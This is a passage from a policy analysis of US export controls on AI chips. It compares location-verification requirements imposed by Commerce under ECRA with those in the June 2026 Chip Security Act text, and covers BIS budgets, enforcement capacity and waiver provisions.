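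BIS may not get all of this, because Congress gave it much less than it requested for 2026. The bureau asked for $303 million that year. Legis1 reports that the 2027 request would raise its total budget by $215 million to $450 million, which implies a current budget of about $235 million. Congress did approve a 23% increase for 2026 and set aside several million dollars for semiconductor enforcement, according to Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*. Peters had described a proposed 123% increase for enforcement alone, but the actual increase was about 40%, from $87 million in 2025 to $122 million in 2026.

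Kessler did not mention location verification in his prepared testimony, and none of the amounts he described was for ping servers or a database of chip locations. His stated priorities were investigators, officials abroad, technical staff and large penalties. He said BIS's penalties had risen from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, and cited the cases against Applied Materials and Bosch and a $95 million penalty against Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip design software.

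Large penalties do little to deter a shell company. Adding officials in Southeast Asia would help more, but they would first have to know which buildings to visit. They could learn this from location reports.

Committee members also raised problems that a location check would not have solved. Huizenga pressed Kessler about the May 2026 guidance, which appeared to let Chinese companies keep Blackwell chips they had obtained through loopholes or smuggling. BIS already knew those chips were in the wrong hands and had to decide what to do about them. Representative Young Kim's office (2026) reports that she asked about Chinese companies getting American-designed chips through the overseas subsidiaries of chip factories. That problem concerned who was allowed to buy the chips.

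### Whether BIS could run a verification system

The servers themselves look affordable. The higher IAPS estimate, $12.5 million a year, is about a tenth of the enforcement unit's current budget and 7% of the increase Kessler requested. It is less than the extra $20 million he wanted for the import investigations.

Following up on missed checks would take much more work. Suppose the system covered 100,000 GPUs, roughly the number Nvidia reports for its Fleet Intelligence software, and each week 1% of them missed their weekly check for innocent reasons. BIS would receive 1,000 alerts a week. Each of its 25 officials abroad would have 40 to follow up, on top of the inspections they already do. With 65 officials, each would have about 15.

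The actual burden would be lighter, since many of the GPUs that stopped responding would be in the same few buildings and most would respond again the following week. But BIS still could not investigate every failure. As in the invented Johor license, it would need operators to explain failures first and an outside verifier to send it only the cases that looked serious, such as 400 GPUs that stopped responding in one data center on the same day.

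A shortage of inspectors would be a reason to adopt the system if BIS designed it that way. But if BIS collected the alerts without the staff to read them, the system would record smuggling after the fact and prevent very little of it.

BIS would also need people who can judge whether a signed report is trustworthy, for example by testing whether someone could copy a GPU's secret key. BIS might hire some of them into the 38 technical positions, although Kessler justified those positions by citing work BIS already does. Commerce could draw on CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 study from Georgetown University that assesses which methods are viable, what they would cost and what the government would need to implement them.

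### Why Commerce has not acted

There is almost no public evidence for one possible explanation, that Commerce thinks it lacks the authority. BIS officials told Senate staff in 2024 that no legal constraint kept them from setting mandatory compliance measures. Estevez spoke as if Commerce could impose a mandate once the technology worked, and BIS asked buyers about ping times in 2025. Commerce's lawyers might still have doubts about particular instruments, especially an order to redesign chips, and would have little reason to publish them.

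Another explanation is that Commerce accepts that it has the authority but doubts the technology. This is probably correct for the previous administration, since Estevez said more or less the same in 2024. His successors' views are harder to know. The White House's use of the word "explore" suggests that it was not yet convinced in July 2025, and Kratsios described changes to chips that people were still discussing. The government does not seem to have published what the exploration found, or whether it took place. Nvidia's decision in November 2026 to require location software abroad makes doubts about the technology harder to defend.

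Kessler's and Peters's testimony fits a third explanation, that Commerce prefers other tools. Both men described smuggling as a serious problem and asked for people, money and penalties to deal with it. But officials go to budget hearings to ask for money, so this evidence is weaker than it looks. Kessler could have favored a location rule and still left it out of his statement, because the rule would not need an appropriation if exporters paid for the checks.

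Commerce has also been slow to use powers that nobody disputes, which none of these explanations accounts for. By July 2026, BIS had gone eight months without adding to the Entity List, and critics in both parties took this as a sign that trade diplomacy with Beijing had come first. On November 13, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Treasury, State, Defense and the US Trade Representative had wanted to put Megaspeed on an export control list for months, but that Commerce was in charge (Broadband Breakfast's *Bessent Blames Lutnick's Commerce Department For Not Restricting Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026)). The government restricted Megaspeed and six other companies later that month, and lawmakers asked why it had taken so long (International Business Times' *US Blacklists Nvidia-Linked Firm Over China Chip Fears* (2026)).

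Bessent had an interest in blaming another department, and Commerce may have had reasons for the delay that it hasn't made public. Still, BIS routinely lists companies. If its leaders were reluctant to list Megaspeed, it is not surprising that they did not volunteer for a new and more contentious program.

Some outside experts anticipated this in 2025. Chris Miller, who wrote a well-known history of the chip industry, told Transformer that White House policy had shifted toward protecting American chip companies' market share. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, argued that location verification makes sense only if the government cares about restricting China's access to chips, and that it might soon stop caring. The November 2026 rule suggests that at least part of the government still cares. But the National Security Council, one of the three bodies assigned in the Action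 Plan to explore location verification, helped direct that rule. It therefore had an obvious opportunity to include a location requirement, and BIS did not mention one when it announced the rule.

Lutnick faces scrutiny over his role in keeping Megaspeed off the restricted list, and the Senate Banking Committee voted to subpoena him if he did not appear voluntarily, according to Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Senate Panel Moves To Subpoena Commerce Secretary Lutnick* (2026). On December 3, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) announced that he would testify before the committee on December 17. Senators could ask him whether he thinks ECRA already lets him require location verification and, if so, why he hasn't.

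## Acting by statute compared with acting by agency rule

The Chip Security Act would require location verification, which Commerce can now choose whether to impose. It would also give BIS clear authority for a worldwide location rule, which is harder to defend under ECRA than a license condition. But the text Huizenga offered in June 2026 lets Commerce decide how to check chips, and audits could be enough.

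That text is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), dated June 28. Huizenga proposed adding it to the House version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill.

### The bill in early December 2026

The bill was close to passing but was not yet law. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the NDAA, according to Cooper and Burke (2026) in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), citing Politico, reports that Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signaled support on December 3 for adding a group of chip bills. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that Scott's approval was the last one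 needed to attach three bills, including the Chip Security Act, and that Bloomberg expected the negotiated text within days. That text could differ from the June version. Congress could still drop the bill, as it did in 2025 with the Gain AI Act, another chip measure in the defense package, after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House backing.

### How the bill became looser

The original bill was shorter and stricter. The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025), which Cotton introduced in May 2025, would have given Commerce 180 days to require every covered chip to have mechanisms that "implement location verification" before it went abroad. License holders would have had to promptly report to BIS any credible information that a chip was in the wrong place or that someone had tampered with it.

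The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser version in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main clause, which gave Commerce a year and required security mechanisms "to the maximum extent practicable." In the June text, that phrase became "to the extent consistent with the recommendations" in a report that Commerce must write and send to Congress, so Commerce's own recommendations would limit its duty. If it recommended only yearly inventories, it would have a good argument that the law required nothing more.

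Under the June text, Commerce also no longer has to make companies report suspected diversion. Its final rule "may" require them to tell BIS when a check fails to confirm that a chip has stayed out of a forbidden country. But the June text's approach to failed checks is more realistic, because Commerce must allow a reasonable time to verify or repair the mechanism.

The June text expands one of BIS's powers, which is to demand information for a register of chips. The original bill let BIS demand it only from companies with a license or other authorization. The June text covers anyone involved in designing, making, selling, distributing or physically guarding chips going abroad. BIS could therefore ask a warehouse operator in Singapore which chips it holds, even if the operator never applied for a license.

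### What the June text would add

| Question | Under ECRA now | Under the June 2026 text |
|---|---|---|
| Must Commerce require checks? | No | Yes. It "shall require" them |
| When? | No deadline | Report in 210 days, proposed rule in 270, final rule in one year |
| Which sales does the requirement cover? | Those that BIS covers by license, exception or rule | Exports, reexports and in-country transfers of data center AI chips, with or without a license |
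| May BIS verify locations and keep a register? | Probably, by combining several general powers | Yes, expressly. The register may include each chip's location and current user |
| How can Commerce end the requirement? | By changing its own rule | By a waiver, after making three findings and giving Congress 30 days' notice |
| Is there ordinary court review under the APA? | No | No |

If the President signed this text on December 20, 2026, Commerce's report would be due on July 18, 2027, the proposed rule on September 16, and the final rule on December 20. Commerce would have about three months after the proposed rule's deadline to collect comments, consider them and revise the rule.

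The June text would change the law most for sales that need no license. To require a location check on a chip shipped to Poland, for example, BIS would otherwise have to impose a license requirement first or rely on a general power under ECRA, such as the one over compliance measures. The June text would let it require the check directly. Chipmakers would also find it much harder to argue that BIS has no authority to regulate products, because Congress would have told it to require mechanisms that work through "software-, firmware-, or hardware-enabled" security.

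The express power to verify locations would help with older chips because it covers a chip that "has been exported." BIS could ask the company in Johor about GPUs that arrived two years earlier. But the duty to have a security mechanism applies when a chip crosses a border, changes hands, or is put to a different use. The June text does not clearly make it illegal for the Johor company to keep running the same GPUs without a mechanism.

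Several other gaps would remain:

- The required mechanism must show whether a chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern," such as China. It need not show which Malaysian building the chip is in.
- Commerce must study mechanisms that detect illegal access to chips, but the requirement itself covers only diversion. A Shenzhen company renting GPUs in Johor over the internet could pass unnoticed.
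- The text borrows ECRA's definitions of exports, reexports and transfers. For a GPU shipped straight from Taiwan to Malaysia, BIS would probably still depend on its foreign direct product rules.

Breaking the new rule would count as a violation of ECRA, so BIS could use its existing penalties. The text does not raise them.

### Hardware, kill switches and the waiver

The June text lists things it does not "direct" Commerce to do. These include requiring kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely; geofencing, which would stop a chip from working outside an approved area; and location mechanisms that need physical changes to hardware. Companies that only manufacture chips, such as TSMC, would not have to comply on behalf of the companies that design them, and no requirement would apply to chips inside the United States.

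The Chip Security Act does not require hardware changes, which is a concession to the industry, but it does not bar Commerce from requiring them. Commerce could not cite the Act as an order to do so and would have to rely on ECRA, where its case is weakest. A chipmaker would probably add that Congress had considered hardware changes and chosen to leave them out. Commerce could answer that Congress declined to require them but did not forbid them.

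Ping-based verification would mostly avoid this problem. A GPU that already holds a secret key needs only new software or firmware to answer a timed challenge. But a chip whose key was too easy to steal might need new hardware.

The same list is meant to preserve Commerce's other powers, but the wording is awkward. Read literally, it means only that the Act does not direct the Secretary to "limit any other enforcement authority" under ECRA. An opponent could argue that writing license conditions is a regulatory power, not an "enforcement" power, and that the Act's detailed scheme replaces it. This argument seems weak, because the waiver provision is written as if Commerce can still use "any and all authorities" under ECRA. Congress could still remove the doubt by changing a few words to state plainly that the Act leaves all of Commerce's ECRA powers intact.

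To waive a requirement, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and find that:

- the mechanisms unduly burden American competitiveness
- requiring them is inconsistent with national security
- Commerce's ECRA powers have not adequately dealt with competition from foreign chips that the Act doesn't cover

All three findings are necessary. Commerce must also send Congress a detailed quantitative analysis at least 30 days beforehand. Congress would have no veto, but it would have time to object or hold a hearing. By comparison, Commerce announced the end of the AI Diffusion Rule in a press release.

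### Audits and attestations could satisfy the law

Under the June text, a "chip security mechanism" can be an audit, an attestation, a ping or any other method that Commerce decides can show "with significant confidence" that a chip has not been diverted. Commerce may also vary the method by region and company.

It could, for example, set different terms for three buyers. An American cloud company in Johor could attest twice a year that all its GPUs were accounted for. A research institute in Warsaw could have an auditor count its GPUs once a year. A new cloud company in Kuala Lumpur could be required to answer weekly pings and accept inspections. All three arrangements appear to fit the definition, but only the third uses the technology that the trade associations have called untested.

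Under the law, an attestation would count only if it came from an American company, a subsidiary of one, or a company that Commerce considers reliable. American companies and their subsidiaries would also have to certify continuous and secure control over the chips, including repairs and disposal.

The bill is less clear about audits. Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, notes that it requires only "periodic" inspections. An operator who knows the date could bring in borrowed GPUs or, as prosecutors allege in the Super Micro case, set up dummy servers. Rehman argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The June text wouldn't prevent Commerce from requiring this, but it doesn't oblige Commerce to do so.

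Some supporters describe the bill in stronger terms. Faisal quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren as wanting every chip that leaves the country "tagged so we can tell what country it goes to." Commerce could write a rule like that under the June text, but it could also write one that relied mainly on paper inventories, as long as it could plausibly call the result "reliable verification." A court would be unlikely to settle the question, since the text keeps ECRA's exemption from ordinary judicial review.

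### The case for a rule

BIS could act much sooner by using its existing powers. It could add a location condition to the next license it grants, or publish an interim final rule that takes effect immediately. The statutory requirement might not take effect until late 2027, and smugglers could move many GPUs before then.

Rehman treats the bill's deadlines as the latest dates for action and wants Commerce to move faster. Commerce could do so to a point, but the main requirement depends on the recommendations in its report, so it could not easily impose that requirement under the new law before finishing the report. To act in January, Commerce would still have to use ECRA.

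The weakness of this argument is that Commerce has had these powers all along. The White House asked it to explore location verification in July 2025, and more than 16 months later it had not announced a requirement. A rule could take effect in three days, but only once Commerce writes it. ECRA is clearly the quicker route if Commerce wants location checks, but a one-year statutory deadline might produce a requirement sooner if the department is reluctant or busy with other things.

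The deadline would be hard to enforce, however. When an agency misses a deadline set by Congress, someone harmed by the delay can usually sue under the APA to make it act. The exemption in the June text rules out such a suit. A plaintiff could ask for a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes an official perform a clear duty, but courts rarely grant these, and probably no company would want to sue for more export regulation. Congress would have to apply the pressure itself, through hearings, budgets and the confirmation of officials.

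A rule is also easier to correct than a statute. If BIS found that 5% of honest operators' GPUs missed their weekly ping because of firewalls, it could change the schedule within days. If smugglers learned to copy the keys in one GPU model, BIS could require inspections for that model. License conditions are even more flexible because BIS can write different ones for each buyer.

The statute would leave Commerce some flexibility, because the department would write the details in a regulation and could change them later. But the first requirement must use techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the Act becomes law. If the President signed it in December 2026 and someone invented a much better method in June 2027, Commerce might have to wait for the Act's second stage to require that method.

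In the second stage, Commerce would assess possible improvements within two years of enactment and annually for the next three years. It could require an improvement up to two years after completing an assessment. If the Act were signed in December 2026, the first assessment would be due in December 2028, and Commerce could take until December 2030 to impose what it had recommended. It could move faster under ECRA if the courts agreed that the Act preserved its ECRA powers.

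### The case for a statute

A statute would be much harder than an agency rule for a later administration to undo. BIS abandoned the Diffusion Rule less than four months after publishing it, and a future under secretary could remove a location rule just as quickly. The June text of the Chip Security Act sets no expiration date for its main requirement, which would stay in force until Congress repealed it.

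An administration that disliked the law could still weaken it. It could replace weekly pings with yearly audits without a waiver, as long as it could defend the audits as reliable. It could also decline to add improvements, since under the June text Commerce "may" require them. The original bill obliged Commerce to require any additional mechanism it found appropriate. The first assessment of improvements would be due a month before the next presidential term begins, so officials who had no part in the original rule would probably decide how to respond to the assessment.

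The lasting part would be the minimum requirement that every covered chip that went abroad have some form of reliable check. Commerce could waive it only after consulting three other departments, making the required findings and notifying Congress. This minimum is lower than the one Cotton proposed in 2025, but no minimum exists today.

The statute would also reduce legal risk, although by how much depends on the requirement. It would add almost nothing for a condition in a new license, which already carries very little risk, but would help far more with a requirement for all exporters. After *Learning Resources*, a court might require clear language from Congress, which the June text provides, before allowing BIS to change the export terms for every advanced GPU.

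A statute would not protect every rule Commerce might write. A company could still bring a constitutional claim if Commerce took its property or taxed its exports, and it could object if Commerce went outside the statute, for instance by applying the Act to a data center in Ohio. But most lawsuits would then be about whether a particular check goes too far, not whether BIS may require location checks at all, and BIS should find those cases much easier to win.

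Companies would benefit from knowing that a statutory requirement would probably survive the next election. This matters most to chipmakers, which design products years ahead, but it also matters to cloud companies choosing between GPU models.

When the bill became law, a data center operator in Johor would know that its next GPUs would need some kind of location check, but it might not learn for a year whether to install a ping server, hire an auditor or sign a form. An interim final rule would specify the method on the day BIS published it, though that requirement might not last.

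Nvidia has started to fill this gap by requiring neoclouds abroad to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Martin (2026) notes in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the software is free to them. Commerce could accept it as a security mechanism under either a statute or an agency rule. The neoclouds would have little new to do, though Nvidia's commercial interest would still be a concern.

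### Allies and suspicious customers

Allied governments would have reason to prefer the statute because it would require Commerce to ask how its rule should work in countries whose laws keep data within their borders or otherwise protect it, and to offer flexibility where those laws required it. For example, if a European country barred operators from sending detailed location records abroad, Commerce might accept a local auditor's report instead.

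Commerce's report would also have to include any recommendations for loosening export controls on chips with security mechanisms. Cotton's original bill expressed the hope that better security would allow larger shipments to more partners. But a recommendation would not itself authorize any exports. Commerce could already use ECRA to create a license exception that rewards a country such as Malaysia for accepting location checks. On this point a rule offers allies more than the statute, because BIS could announce the checks and the reward together.

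The statute might also help Nvidia reassure customers who fear that location software is a first step toward remote control. Nvidia could show them a public law that does not require kill switches or geofencing. The law does not prohibit these features either, so Congress could strengthen the reassurance by adding a prohibition. Commerce could then not use them even if they later proved safe and effective.

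In July, Beijing denounced the plan to put the three chip measures in the defense bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It would probably object to a BIS rule too. An administration might find a rule easier to trade away in negotiations with Beijing. That is an advantage to a President who wants bargaining power and a drawback to legislators who want location checks to stay.

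### Public comment and money

BIS can write a location rule without asking the public first. Under the June text, it would have to publish a proposal and consult chip companies, security and privacy experts, and academics, among others. Consultation would probably improve the rule, because data center operators know how often GPUs go offline for repairs, and security researchers could try to defeat a proposed method before smugglers did.

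These duties seem to conflict with the clause that exempts the Act from ordinary administrative procedure. Commerce probably must follow the steps that Congress wrote into the Act but not the additional ones in the APA. If Commerce skipped the proposed rule altogether, a challenger could cite the violation of a specific and mandatory command, as the *Changji* test requires. A challenger would have a much weaker case against a short and superficial consultation, because the text lets the Secretary decide how to consult the public.

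BIS could get most of the same benefit without the statute by voluntarily publishing a proposed rule. It could also issue an interim final rule and revise it after reading the comments, but companies would have to comply with the first version in the meantime. Under either route, BIS would need approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act before it could punish companies for failing to file most location reports.

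Funding is a problem for both a statute and an agency rule. The June text provides no money, and authorization acts normally don't, because Congress funds agencies through separate spending bills. Commerce would still have to produce the initial report, write the regulation, assess improvements four times and study foreign competition every year. If it used its power to keep a register of chips, it would also need staff to maintain it.

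With a rule, BIS could match the size of the program to its staff. It might begin with new licenses for Malaysia and add other countries once it could handle the reports. The statute covers chips going to any foreign country, so Commerce would have less control over the program's size. It could still limit its own costs by making companies pay auditors and by asking for very little in low-risk countries. The statute would also give BIS a stronger case for funding because Congress would have ordered the program, although Congress does not always fund what it orders.

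### A rule now and a statute later

Commerce could combine the two approaches by starting with the instruments that carry the least legal risk and letting Congress settle the harder questions.

Suppose BIS began adding location conditions to new licenses for Malaysia, Singapore and the other three newly restricted countries in January 2027. It could also ask American cloud companies there to report their chips' locations, as a trial. If the Chip Security Act had become law in December, BIS would have about six months of results when its report was due in July. It would know how many GPUs missed their checks, how many of those were merely broken, and whether inspectors had found anything the pings missed. BIS would then base its recommendations to Congress on actual use, including by some buyers with a reason to cheat.

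This approach would also answer part of the industry's objection. License conditions would provide the tests that the trade associations want before a mandate, and they would affect only companies that had asked for permission to buy.

If BIS set license conditions before the final rule, an operator might spend money on ping servers in January and learn in December that the rule required a different method. BIS could reduce that risk by promising to accept the earlier method for a few years unless someone defeated it. The early conditions would also miss most sales that need no license, which would encourage smugglers to buy in other countries until the worldwide rule took effect.

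A broad BIS rule published while Congress was still negotiating would also carry a political risk, because opponents could argue that the bill had become unnecessary. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, already argues for a defense bill that does not harm the AI chip industry. A few license conditions would give opponents less reason to call the bill unnecessary, because they would leave the worldwide requirement to Congress.

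Congress has legislated after a BIS rule before, with the foreign direct product rule for Iran. A later statute can remove doubts about an earlier rule or correct its mistakes. The June text would do this only indirectly, since it does not mention any location requirement that BIS might already have imposed. If BIS acted first, Congress could add a sentence confirming those requirements until the final rule replaced them. Without that sentence, the early requirements would still depend on ECRA, which should be enough for a license condition but might not be for a worldwide rule.
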